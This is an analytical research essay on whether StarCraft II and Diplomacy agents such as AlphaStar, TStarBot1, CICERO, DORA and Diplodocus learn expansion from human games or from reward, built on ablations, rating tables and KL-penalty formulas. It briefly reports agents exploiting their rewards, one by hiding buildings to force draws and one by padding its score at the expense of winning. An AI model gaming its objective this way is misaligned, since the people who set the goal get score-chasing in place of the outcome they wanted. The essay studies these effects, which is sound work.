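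To beat an opponent that never acts, a player only has to build some soldiers, find the enemy's buildings and destroy them. An agent that often fails at this probably cannot run one base properly, so a second would help it little. A failure to expand would therefore not show that reward cannot teach expansion, and any extra bases the agent did build might have come from nearly random actions. Vinyals and colleagues did not report how many bases or workers any of these agents built, because the ablation measured only strength.

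The human-free agent had about a twentieth of the training that a main agent received in the full league, so its rating after two days is weak evidence of how it would perform after 44. A less serious concern is that the test opponents all descended from human play, which might have put an agent with an unfamiliar style at a disadvantage. The Very Easy bot was rated on the same scale and did better, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main problem.

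Reinforcement learning that started from the imitator gained only 84 points over imitation, but adding the KL penalty gained another 380, and adding z another 140. The human data therefore mattered throughout training, not just as a starting point.

One test that could separate copying from reward is to weaken the penalty and see what happens to both expansion and results. DeepMind published only the results. Without the penalty, the agent played worse, but the ratings don't show how many bases it built. If it stopped building them, we could suspect that the penalty had been protecting a useful habit that reward training was losing. If it built as many as before, it lost strength for some other reason, such as poorer fighting.

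### What reward training changed

The full AlphaStar improved greatly after imitation training. DeepMind entered both the imitation policies and the final agents in Blizzard's online ranking, where they played people from anonymous accounts.

| Race | Rating after imitation | Final rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 |
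| Average | 3,699 | 6,053 | 2,353 |

Under Blizzard's rating model, even the smallest of these gains means the final agent would beat the version trained only by imitation in almost every game. Most of AlphaStar's strength at the top level therefore came after imitation. The added strength could have come from better fighting, a better economy or both.

The published evidence about strategy concerns which army units the agents build. One chart compares the units built by the Protoss imitator, which could already build every Protoss unit, with those built by the final Protoss agent.

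The chart of how the unit mix changed during league training leaves out workers and measures each unit as a fraction of the most common one. It therefore shows changes in the proportions of units but not in their total number, so an agent that doubled its economy and built twice as many of everything would look the same as before.

### Counting bases in the released games

DeepMind released recordings of all the games that AlphaStar played online, including those of the imitation policies and the final agents. Someone could use them to count how many bases and workers AlphaStar and its human opponent had at fixed times in each game, such as after four, six and eight minutes.

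The opponent's count matters because matchmaking pairs players of similar strength. The imitator mostly faced ordinary ranked players, while the final agent faced some of the best in Europe. Stronger players may expand earlier, and an agent may expand differently in response. Comparing AlphaStar with its opponent in the same game would remove some of the effect of the opponent's strength, as well as differences between maps.

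A final agent that expanded clearly more than both its imitator and its opponents would be the most informative result. The KL penalty pulled AlphaStar towards the imitator, so the penalty could not easily explain a move away from it. The pseudo-rewards for following a human build order could explain such a move, but they covered only the first 20 things a player built, so later bases would be better evidence. If the final agent built its fourth base much sooner than the imitator did, the reward for winning would be the most likely cause.

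If the final agent expanded less than the imitation-trained agent it started from, and still won far more, that would also suggest that reward had an effect. In either case, reward would have changed how much the agent expanded, but it may not be why the agent expanded in the first place.

If the counts were about the same, the test would settle very little. Copying might have fixed the number of bases, or people might already have been expanding about as much as is good for winning. The sample is also small, at 30 games per race for the imitation policies and 30 for the final agents. Suppose the number of bases at eight minutes varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 30 would be

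0.8 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.21,

so a difference of less than about 0.4 bases could easily be chance.

Every agent in the recordings began by training on human games, so counting expansions cannot show whether AlphaStar needed those games to learn to expand. Answering that question requires agents that learned to play without human records.

### Learning to win without replays

In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on the full game of StarCraft II without using human games. They gave each type of agent 100 training runs of 600 million steps, with different settings. The agents had a reason to survive, but none won a game against the easiest built-in opponent.

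The most successful agent that learned from the result of the game played Terran, a race that can lift some buildings off the ground. It learned to move these buildings out of the enemy's reach until the 30-minute limit ended the game in a draw, which was worth more than a loss. The agent received the same reward that AlphaStar later did, and it learned this tactic before it learned to gather more resources.

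Tencent's TStarBot1, built before the company copied AlphaStar's league, provides better evidence. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agent learned from scratch to play Zerg against Zerg on one map, using no human replays and rewarded only for the result of the game. After one or two days of training, its best version won at least 90% of its games against each of the nine lower levels of the built-in opponent, and 81% against the tenth, which cheats. The team observed that the agent tended to build three or four bases to boost its economy.

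So an agent can learn to expand with no human games to copy and no reward for resources. This is the clearest evidence in StarCraft for the reward explanation, but the designers helped the agent a great deal. They replaced the game's controls with 165 ready-made actions. When the agent chose the action for building a Hatchery, the Zerg base, a program picked a worker, found a valid spot near minerals and gave the orders. Another action sent workers to mine.

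This made expansion easy to discover. To speed up training, the team also removed all but three of the 100 combat actions, leaving 68 actions. A game took about 300 to 1,200 decisions, so an agent that chose evenly among the 68 would pick the Hatchery between four and 18 times per game, although it would not always have the resources to build one. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, so a version trained without human games might play for a very long time before it built a base in a sensible place and sent workers there.

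Still, a ready-made action for expanding does not determine when or how often the agent uses it. If extra bases had made TStarBot1 lose, training should have taught it to stop using the action. Human designers made expansion possible, but the agent apparently kept expanding because it was rewarded for doing so.

That conclusion rests on a single sentence reporting an observation, without counts or a comparison. Sun and colleagues also tested a policy that chose actions at random, which won 13% of its games against the weakest bot and none against the rest, but they did not report how many bases it built. If it also tended to end up with three or four, training may have had little to do with the number. The opponents may also have mattered, because some of the built-in bots that TStarBot1 trained against received extra resources, which would make a larger economy especially useful. A Hatchery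 also produces the larvae from which Zerg units grow, so a Zerg player may want one for producing units as well as for gathering resources.

TStarBot1 played far below AlphaStar's level. It won two of 11 informal games against people in the Platinum and Diamond leagues, who could beat it consistently once they noticed that it often rushed early with cheap units. It also tended to build several bases, but the rushes show that it was not simply accumulating as much as it could.

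### What other designs leave in

Other StarCraft agents trained with little or no human data had more human influence than their training methods suggest, or could not expand at all. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent built at Berkeley that learned mostly by self-play. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent built at Nanjing University. *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elnabarawy, Arroyo and Wunsch, 2020) tries a search method on an exercise in which the player must produce as many soldiers as possible in a fixed time.

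| Agent | Use of human games | Could it build a new base? | Reward or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2017 agents | None | Yes, through the ordinary controls | Result of the game, or Blizzard score |
| TStarBot1 | None | Yes, with one ready-made action | Result of the game |
| Berkeley agent | Copied a published human opening | Yes, with one ready-made action | Change in its population lead |
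| Nanjing agent | Took its ready-made actions from expert replays | No | Units and buildings, plus the result |
| Search agent | None | No | Number of soldiers |

For its first two minutes, the Berkeley agent followed a script copied from a human build order on a website. Zerg players usually start a second base within about a minute, so the script probably made the agent's first expansion. After that, a neural network chose what to build every five seconds.

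Its reward also favoured growth. Write d_t for the agent's supply at time t minus its opponent's, where supply is the game's measure of population. At each step the agent received

r_t = d_t − d_{t−1}.

These rewards add up to the difference between the first and last values, so the agent was in effect playing for the largest population lead at the end of the game. A new base uses up a worker, so building one lowers the reward slightly at first and raises it later if the base helps the agent train more units. Any expansion would then resemble CICERO's pursuit of supply centres, because the agent was rewarded for something close to size. Lee and colleagues chose this reward because win-or-lose signals arrived too rarely and slowed training. They did not report how many bases the agent built.

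Pang and colleagues built the Nanjing agent's actions by finding the most common sequences of commands in expert replays and turning them into code. They did not let the agent open a second base, so it could not have copied expansion. On a small map, it still beat the strongest built-in bot that does not cheat in 93% of games. Beating the built-in bots therefore does not prove that an agent has learned to expand.

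This agent did learn to grow its economy in another way. It trained workers until it had nearly enough, then trained soldiers, and then attacked. The reward encouraged this because it counted units and buildings as well as wins. When the team used the Blizzard score instead, the agent sometimes kept building up its score and missed the best opportunity to attack. Here the agent clearly accumulated things at the expense of winning, and the reward is enough to explain why.

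At each step, the search agent could do nothing, train a worker, train a soldier, or build one of two kinds of building, neither of which was a new base. It produced 84 to 94 soldiers in all but its shortest search. Elnabarawy and colleagues call this similar to a novice's result, although DeepMind's novice tester had averaged 138. The result suggests that a program can learn to balance workers and soldiers without human games, at least when people have already narrowed its choices to five.

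Human knowledge can also enter through the game an agent practices on. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a hand-designed, simplified version of StarCraft, then moved it to the real game. It beat the strongest non-cheating bot in 99% of games after about an hour of training. They describe this approach as "injecting human knowledge". A simplified game can contain its designers' beliefs about which parts of the economy matter, even though the agent never sees a replay.

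### Newer agents and the knowledge in language models

Researchers who followed DeepMind's approach kept using human games. Han and colleagues report that Tencent's later agent began by imitating replays from a set of 309,571. DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), is a benchmark for learning from stored human games. The researchers had nearly five million games available before they selected for skill.

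Researchers still train agents entirely from scratch, but on much smaller problems. *Two-Bridge* (2026) tests agents on a task that combines movement and combat, without demonstrations or scripts. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, a thousandth of the training in AlphaStar's ablation, and performed poorly in most versions of the task. Because the agents did not play full games, they had little chance to show whether a growing economy would help them win one.

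Most recent work on the full game uses language models, which often choose a general plan and leave the details to scripts. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) criticises an earlier system for this and instead has a small language model control the detailed actions. After fine-tuning, the model won 73% of its games against the strongest fair bot.

Language models may learn how to expand without training on StarCraft replays, from the enormous amount of human writing they train on, which includes a great deal about when to build a second base. Developers sometimes add more advice to the prompt. In *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025), written expert advice, rather than recordings of expert games, helped an agent collect 20% more minerals in the first five minutes than the baseline and train more workers.

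The strongest recent results without replays come from programs written by language models. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave AI coding agents a description of the game, access to its raw controls, and an empty file. Each agent wrote a program, tried it in the game and revised it, with no deadline. The finished program then played without calling the language model.

In three sessions of 16 games each against the strongest cheating bot, programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6-astra won 16, 5 and 12 games. Programs written by Anthropic's Fable 5 won none against that bot. The programs did not learn from human replays or from a reward in StarCraft training, although the coding agents that wrote them could see whether they won. They are strong compared with earlier agents that used no human data, but these games do not show how they would do against people. According to an informal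 estimate that Sun and colleagues cite, the strongest cheating bot plays about as well as a human in the top 30% to 50%. AlphaStar was in the top 0.2% of human players.

No published StarCraft II agent appears to match AlphaStar's results against people without starting from human games. The strong agents that don't start from human games all rely on some other substantial human contribution, such as ready-made actions or the text used to train a language model.

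Huang and Xiao report wins but not the number of bases, so their results do not show how much the programs expand. An example from their work on the empire-building game Civilization hints at where the idea of expanding might come from. A coding agent had written a program that built settlers, the units that found new cities, but five of them disappeared soon after completion. The agent attributed the losses to enemy attacks and added escorts, which didn't help. It then found in a log that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food, and changed the program to require a food surplus first. The agent seems to have aimed for new cities from the outset and learned by experiment when there was enough food for them.

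The same could be true in StarCraft, and it should be possible to check, because Huang and Xiao saved and released every intermediate version of the programs. A rule for building a new base is much easier to find in a program than a habit is in AlphaStar's 139 million weights. If the rule appears in the first version, before any games, the idea probably came from the language model. If it appears only after the program has lost for lack of income, the coding agent may have learned from the results that expansion was worthwhile.

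## How human games shaped CICERO's training and play

DeepMind trained AlphaStar on human games, but the finished agent did not use a model of human play during matches. CICERO uses such a model on every turn to predict what people would do. These predictions help it choose which moves to consider, forecast its rivals' moves and, to a small extent, pick its own. Human games also shaped its training, and the strength of their influence varies widely across these uses.

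### The records and the models that imitate them

All of Meta's human games came from webDiplomacy. Of the 125,261 games, 40,408 included the players' messages, almost 13 million in total. Meta trained two anchor policies on these records. The dialogue-reading anchor, which CICERO uses during games, predicts all seven players' orders from the board, the recent moves and the messages that one player has sent and received. The board-only anchor takes no messages as input, and Meta used it to train CICERO through self-play.

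The dialogue-reading anchor also takes a player's rating as an input, given as one of five bands of roughly equal size. Meta set the rating to the top band when it used its dialogue model and when it tested pure imitation, so that these models would copy the better players. Those players presumably judge better when to take a centre, and a model that copies them acquires some of that judgement without receiving a reward.

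Copying also makes an agent vulnerable to the trick in the Paris example, where a rival refers to an agreement that nobody made. In a position that Brown and colleagues describe, an imitation-trained agent playing England had a 94% probability of shipping an army to Norway. After one such message from Russia, it had an 85% probability of shipping the army to Belgium instead. CICERO's planning is meant to prevent such mistakes by also estimating each move's value.

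### Planning with a price on unusual play

CICERO's planning method, outlined earlier, is called piKL. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it for games including chess, Go and Diplomacy without messages. The method treats each turn of Diplomacy as a small game in which every player chooses one action, meaning a full set of orders for all of that player's units. Written out in full, the quantity that player i's policy πᵢ should maximise is

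Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the player's expected final score, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other six players, and τᵢ is the anchor policy. The penalty is

KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(a) × ln( πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a) ),

summed over the player's possible actions.

This formula puts the two policies in the opposite order from the AlphaStar formula given earlier, which changes the behaviour it penalises most. AlphaStar's penalty grows without limit when an agent completely stops doing something people do, whereas CICERO's penalty for this is limited. If people capture a centre 90% of the time and hold 10% of the time, a player who always holds incurs a penalty of λ ln 10, or about 2.3λ. CICERO's penalty is unlimited for actions that people never take, so it is better at preventing strange captures than at preserving ordinary ones. The difference may matter little in practice, since Jacob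 and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical.

Each player's best policy depends on the other players' policies, so piKL finds them all together by repetition. In round t it estimates Q(a), the average score that action a would earn against the policies the other players have used so far. It then computes a new policy, π_new, in which each action's probability is again proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ), and averages it with the earlier ones:

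π_t = ((t − 1)/t) × π_{t−1} + (1/t) × π_new.

The tenth round's policy counts for a tenth of the average. The policies converge towards an equilibrium, where no player could improve their combined score and penalty if only that player changed policy.

Brown and colleagues interpret λ as the gain in expected score that multiplies a player's odds of choosing the better action by e, or about 2.7. With λ = 0.03, if a capture is worth three percentage points more than a hold, the odds of capturing rather than holding are about 2.7 times what they are in human play.

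A small amount of human influence can improve results. In Diplomacy without messages, Jacob and colleagues found that an agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, the agent scored about 5% more than planners with no penalty. The opponents in these games imitated people, so knowing human habits may have been especially useful.

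### Self-play around a fixed anchor

To plan, CICERO uses a value function that estimates the final score each position will lead to. Meta used self-play to get more and better training data for this function, because the human games provided only about 100,000 final results, and a final result is a noisy guide to how good a position was several turns earlier.

Meta started the self-play networks from models trained on human play. On every turn, the software combined the board-only anchor with the current value estimates to produce a policy for all seven players, sampled their moves from it and continued the game. Meta then trained the networks on the results and used the improved versions to play the next games. The anchor never changed, so small departures from human play in one round could not become the baseline for the next.

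Simulating conversations in all these games would have been too expensive. Meta instead used one anchor for the combined action of all seven players:

p(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp( Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", a is the combination of everyone's actions and λ is 0.03. If Austria and Italy often attack Turkey together in human games, this anchor makes the two attacks likely to occur together, as if the players had discussed them.

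The reward in self-play was the final score, which depends on territory, so the value function learned from that reward how much territory is worth. But its estimates rest on the assumption that all seven players will continue to play in a broadly human way. Taking a neighbour's centre gets a lower estimated value if people usually retaliate than if they usually let it go. The human games therefore helped determine how the system valued expansion, even though no person gave the system values for positions.

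### Messages

CICERO's dialogue model began as a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on text from the internet. Meta then trained it on the messages in the 40,408 games, after labelling each message with an intent, meaning the actions that the sender and recipient would most likely take if the conversation stopped there. During a game, the planner supplies the intent, so it determines whether CICERO tries to take Bulgaria, for example, while the dialogue model uses what it learned from people to ask for help.

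The human records still limit what CICERO asks for. When it chooses a move to propose to another player, it considers only actions that are reasonably likely under both its forecast of that player's actions and a model of what people discuss. Among these, it picks the one that benefits it most. Its intents for later turns come from imitation alone.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much messages help CICERO gain territory. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of CICERO played one another and only three could communicate. The most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that includes zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

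Messages mattered much more against agents that only imitate people. One CICERO scored 32.0% on average against six imitators, but 13.7% when it sent no messages. A version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%. Brown and colleagues explain that people who send many friendly messages in human games also tend to act friendly, so the imitators respond to many messages by being friendly. Against six CICEROs, the version that sent more messages scored 15.7%, close to an equal share among seven players.

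People seem harder to influence than the models trained to imitate them. In games that mixed people and CICEROs, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that CICERO succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade a person to change a move, while people succeeded with one another 21.1% of the time. The human records probably affected CICERO's bargaining style more than how much territory it won. Training seems to affect style, since Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that fine-tuning can make language models negotiate more like people.

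### How CICERO picks its own move

Once CICERO has forecast the other players' moves, it chooses the action a that maximises

u(a) + λ × ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Here u(a) is the expected score from the value function, and τ(a) is the probability that the dialogue-reading anchor gives to the action.

Suppose that people in some position would hold 60% of the time and capture a certain centre 1% of the time. The human term favours the hold by

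0.003 × (ln 0.60 − ln 0.01) = 0.003 × ln 60 ≈ 0.012.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so this is about 1.2 percentage points. CICERO makes the capture if it raises its expected score by more than that, even though only one person in a hundred would. In the earlier example of a game about to stop with five powers left, one more centre raised the leader's score by 6.2 percentage points, about five times the amount needed.

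The table shows how the result depends on λ. In forecasts and self-play, players draw their moves at random from a policy, so in those cases the last column gives the gain at which the capture and the hold are equally likely.

| λ | Where Meta used it | Gain needed for the capture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Smallest value in forecasts of other players | 0.4 points |
| 0.003 | CICERO's own move | 1.2 points |
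| 0.03 | Self-play | 12.3 points |
| 0.1 | Close to the second-largest value in forecasts | 40.9 points |
| 0.3 | Largest value in forecasts | 122.8 points, more than a whole game is worth |

The human term can also favour expansion. If people would capture 60% of the time and hold 1% of the time, CICERO will capture even when holding is worth up to 1.2 points more. At this step, copying can change CICERO's choice between capturing and holding only when the two moves are nearly equal in value.

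On the first turn of the game, Meta multiplied the λ values by ten so that the openings would be as varied as people's. If the increase applied to CICERO's own choice, the threshold in the example was about 12 points on that turn.

CICERO also falls back on human habits when nothing it does can affect its score. In an online question session, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, explained that when CICERO is certain to lose, it simply tries to play like a person, which may include retaliating against players who attacked it. Such retaliation would be copied from human play, since no reward depends on it.

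### Moves that CICERO never considers

CICERO's final comparison covers only a few dozen actions, usually a tiny fraction of the legal ones. It draws 30 from the dialogue-reading anchor. It also draws up to 1,024 from the policy learned in self-play and keeps the 30 most likely. From these 60, it keeps the 35 with the highest probability under the anchor and adds one action from the model of what people discuss.

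A rare move can easily fail to get this far. If the 30 draws are independent, an action that people choose 1% of the time has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of appearing among them, and one that people choose 0.1% of the time has about a 3% chance. An action missing from the draws has to come from the self-play policy, which Meta also kept close to human play, and then survive a cut that favours actions people are likely to choose. CICERO draws ten more actions from the anchor when new messages arrive, which improves the odds somewhat.

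CICERO may therefore hold instead of making a capture worth ten points that no person would think of, without ever comparing the two. The filter probably does little to stop ordinary expansion, because people often take centres when they can. It is more likely to exclude unusual ways of gaining territory and unusual reasons for leaving a centre alone.

### How forecasts of other players change the decision

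CICERO forecasts each rival's move by running piKL between itself and that rival, using the anchor policy that reads dialogue. It draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, and raises these values when a position is uncertain. A simulated player with a high λ follows human habits almost regardless of the score, while one with a low λ plays mostly to win.

These forecasts can matter more than the human term in CICERO's own choice. Suppose that taking a neighbour's centre gains five points if the neighbour accepts the loss and costs ten if the neighbour retaliates. If CICERO expects retaliation 10% of the time, the capture is worth

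0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points,

and CICERO takes the centre. If it expects retaliation 30% of the time, the capture is worth only 0.5 points, too little to overcome the 1.2-point preference for holding in the example above. A modest change in how CICERO expects people to behave has moved the value of the capture by three points.

The human contribution to CICERO's play is hard to measure. At the last step, we can calculate exactly how much the human records favour a move. But the expected score in the same formula also depends on human records, through the value function and the forecasts, and we cannot tell from the formula how different it would be without them. These indirect effects are probably much larger than the direct one. They also differ from copying, since a player who holds because they expect a neighbour to retaliate is using knowledge of people to pursue a score.

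### What Meta's tests leave out

Meta tested several versions of CICERO by playing one agent against six copies of another. An agent as strong as its opponents would score about 14.3%.

| Single agent | Against six imitators | Against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO with a value function trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| CICERO without messages, sent or read | 10.8% | 10.5% |
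| Imitator | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The last column is more useful here because sending more messages made little difference against CICEROs. The imitator scored less than a third of an equal share. Planning with a value function trained only on human games raised the score to 8.2%, and using the value function from self-play raised it to 14.3%. Since the score mostly reflects territory, reward and planning appear to have helped CICERO gain much more territory than it could by copying alone.

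Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four people in each and CICERO in the remaining seats. CICERO won 20 of them, and for each of the seven powers it finished with more centres on average than the people who played that power. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). The sample is small, and the people knew they were playing against a program. In the online league, where opponents were not told they were facing a program, CICERO ranked second of the 19 participants who played at least five games.

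These results show that CICERO is better at winning territory than the models that imitate human play, but not that it is more inclined to expand. An imitator that attacks just as often but coordinates its attacks badly would also end up with few centres.

Every version in the table depends on human games. Even the one that ignores messages uses the board-only anchor. Nobody has published a version of CICERO trained without human data. Its developers expected such an agent to do badly with human partners, because it could settle on ways of cooperating that people don't use. Bakhtin and colleagues had already seen this in Diplomacy without messages, where a self-play method that was superhuman in a two-player version did poorly in games with several people.

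The problem affects the value of territory as well as the choice of allies. Brown and colleagues warn that self-play from scratch may estimate a position's value very differently from what it is worth in games with people. An agent whose practice opponents never punished a greedy neighbour might take too many centres, while one whose opponents always did might take too few. A CICERO trained without human games could therefore lose to people and still pursue territory just as strongly as the original.

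*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests a range of general-purpose language models on the full game, including messages, but these models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so their results can't show how an agent would play without human data. The closest available evidence comes from Diplomacy without messages, for which Meta trained an agent from scratch.

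## Diplomacy agents with little or no human data

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta presented DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration) as the first agent to learn seven-player Diplomacy without human game records. It learned to take territory but cooperated badly with players who had not trained the same way.

### How DORA learns

DORA has two neural networks, and both start with random weights. The value network estimates each player's final score from the position on the board. The proposal network suggests actions, because a player has far too many to compare them all. During training, copies of the agent play all seven powers, and every turn follows the same steps:

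1. The proposal network draws 250 actions for each player, and the program keeps no more than 50 of the most likely.
2. The program simulates where combinations of these actions would lead and uses the value network to score the resulting positions. It then looks for an equilibrium with regret matching, a method that repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have scored better than the ones a player chose.
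3. The program searches for good actions that the proposal network missed. It takes one of the player's likely actions, picks a random place on the map and gives new random orders to the player's units around it. After about 1,000 such changes, it adds the best one to the list if that would raise the player's expected score by more than four percentage points, and then it solves for the equilibrium again.
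4. Each player draws an action from the equilibrium. About 10% of the time it plays a random action from the list instead, so that the games reach a wider range of positions.
5. Training moves the value network towards the score that the equilibrium predicts, and the proposal network towards the equilibrium's actions. An action that the program found by luck in step 3 can therefore become a routine suggestion.

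Leaving out a discount on later rewards, the value network's target for a position s is

r(s) + Σ σ(a) × V(f(s, a)),

where σ(a) is the equilibrium probability of the combined action a, f(s, a) is the position it leads to, and V is the network's current estimate. The reward r(s) comes from the result of the game. Meta used no reward shaping, meaning extra rewards for intermediate progress, so DORA received nothing for taking a centre along the way. The network has to learn which final positions score well, then which earlier positions lead to them, and so on back to the opening. An early capture becomes attractive only after training has connected it to a better result.

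The local changes in step 3 matter because good moves can be very rare. In one game, a French army stood in Tyrolia, next to Austria's home centres. Austria had more than four million legal actions, and only two of them would push the army out and cut off its retreat to the east. Human opponents quickly found such a move, but an earlier version of the agent missed it. A random sample of 1,000 actions would have had less than a 1% chance of including a suitable one. Making small changes to an already sensible action is much more likely to produce one. The final version of DORA learned to suggest the right move without extra search.

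People still supplied DORA's rules, its scoring, and the assumption that neighbouring units should coordinate. But none of these directly helps the agent expand, as TStarBot1's ready-made action for building a base did in StarCraft.

### The two-player game

Meta tested DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria. The map and rules are the same as in the full game, so each side starts with three centres and must gain 15 more to reach the 18 needed to win.

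Five of the variant's best players, ranked between first and 29th on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA after practicing as much as they wanted. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which players consider the harder side. Its overall average was 87%.

Some of that was luck, because DORA chooses its moves partly at random. Suppose it plays one action with 60% probability and another with 40%, and the opponent's move makes them worth +2 and −3. DORA's expected result is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so if it draws the first action, the two points are luck. Bakhtin and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this luck on every turn, which lowered the average to 78%, still far above the 50% of an even match.

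DORA's wins are the best evidence from either game that reward can teach an agent to expand without human examples, since it could not have won without expanding. In Diplomacy, though, expansion is itself the goal.

DORA also succeeded without human data, while AlphaStar's human-free version failed badly. Diplomacy is easier to explore in some respects, because a game takes dozens of turns rather than thousands of steps and the program can calculate exactly what any combination of moves will do. However, an opponent that Meta trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games.

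### Seven players and incompatible alliances

In the seven-player game without messages, Meta matched one copy of an agent against six copies of another. The opponents included two earlier agents, DipNet and SearchBot. DipNet, from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), imitates players from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot, Meta's agent from 2020, adds a one-turn search to networks that learned from human games. The table shows the single agent's average sum-of-squares score, where an equal share is 14.3%. The last agent, HumanDNVI-NPU, learned by a method similar to DORA's but started from human games.

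| Single agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. A player with two centres would score 2.3% if the other six divided the remaining 32 equally, so SearchBot must usually have finished with two centres or fewer. Six DORAs can evidently take territory from an agent that learned from people. However, a single DORA among six SearchBots scored slightly less than an equal share.

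An agent trained without human data can struggle when it is the only one of its kind in a game, because a support order works only if it matches the supported move exactly. Two allies attacking a third player must agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works if both allies expect it, but an agent fails if it expects the other arrangement. Six copies of DORA share expectations that a different agent joining their game lacks.

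This problem arose even between two DORA agents. Meta trained a second DORA agent from a different random start, and each did badly against six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% in one match and 3.2% in the reverse. They had the same rules, reward and training method, so the difference lies in conventions that each run settled on by chance. Reward taught both agents about territory but did not give them a shared way of forming alliances.

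DORA uses a newer type of network than DipNet, so a fairer comparison is with a version of DipNet that Meta retrained with the new type. Against six of the original DipNets, the retrained DipNet scored 23.4% and DORA scored 22.8%. Against six SearchBots, the retrained DipNet scored only 2.1%, while DORA scored 11.0%. So an agent that had never seen a person play gained about as much territory as one that had only copied people, or more. Part of DORA's advantage comes from searching before each move, which the retrained DipNet does not do. When Meta retrained SearchBot with the new type of network, it scored higher than both, with 48.1% against the DipNets and 13.9% against the SearchBots.

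### Adding human games back

HumanDNVI-NPU started from networks trained to imitate people, and a fixed copy of the human policy always proposed the actions during training games. Meta found it did best when training stopped early. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000, and 28.4% after 300,000. A version whose proposals could change during self-play scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000, a drop that could be due to chance.

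Reward training first made these agents much stronger than the people they imitated, but continued training made them worse against opponents with human habits. They probably became worse at predicting what human-like opponents would do, rather than at judging what territory is worth. Meta measured only scores, so the decline could also involve expanding too much or too little.

Meta's next agent was Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues presented in 2022. It keeps most of DORA's training method but starts from an imitation of people and uses piKL, CICERO's planning method. The fixed anchor policy comes from roughly 46,000 games on webDiplomacy. Meta trained two versions, in which the simulated players drew one of two values of λ:

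- Diplodocus-High used 0.01 or 0.1, so every simulated player stayed fairly close to human play.
- Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 or 0.1, so some simulated players could play almost entirely for score.

After the first turn, both versions choose their own moves with λ = 0.0001, thirty times lower than CICERO's. In the earlier example, where people would hold 60% of the time and capture a centre 1% of the time, the human term favours holding by

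0.0001 × ln 60 ≈ 0.0004,

or 0.04 percentage points. CICERO needed a gain of 1.2 points to make that capture. Diplodocus in effect takes whichever action on its list scores best, and human influence reaches the choice through what it learned in training, which actions are on the list, and its forecasts of the other players.

Meta tracked how human-like the agents remained by counting how often an agent's most likely order matched the one the person gave, using about 630 human games held out of the imitation training. As training went on, DORA's predictions diverged from human play, and so did those of an agent that had started from human games but had no penalty. Diplodocus-High kept its accuracy high while its scores improved considerably.

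### The tournament with people

Meta then entered four agents in a 200-game tournament without messages. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The 62 people who took part ranged from beginners to experts. The agents were DORA, the two Diplodocus agents and BRBot, which had trained by playing purely for score (λ = 0) against simulated players that only imitated people.

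Each agent played 50 games. The ranking uses an Elo rating that accounts for opponents' strength and the power each player was assigned. It covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Human data in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human start, strong pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human start, weaker pull for some players | 26% | 3 |
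| BRBot | Practised against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three to four percentage points, too large to rank the top three agents reliably. The gap between them and DORA is more reliable. Diplodocus-High and DORA are 14 points apart, nearly three times the standard error of the difference.

DORA's 13% is a poor result for an agent that had beaten the best two-player specialists, but it is close to an equal share. Against six people, an agent with no human data kept about as much territory as the average player. If copying explains expansion in the other agents, something else must explain it in DORA.

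Human data clearly improved results, but as with CICERO, a higher score does not show a greater eagerness to expand.

### Whether human data restrained aggression

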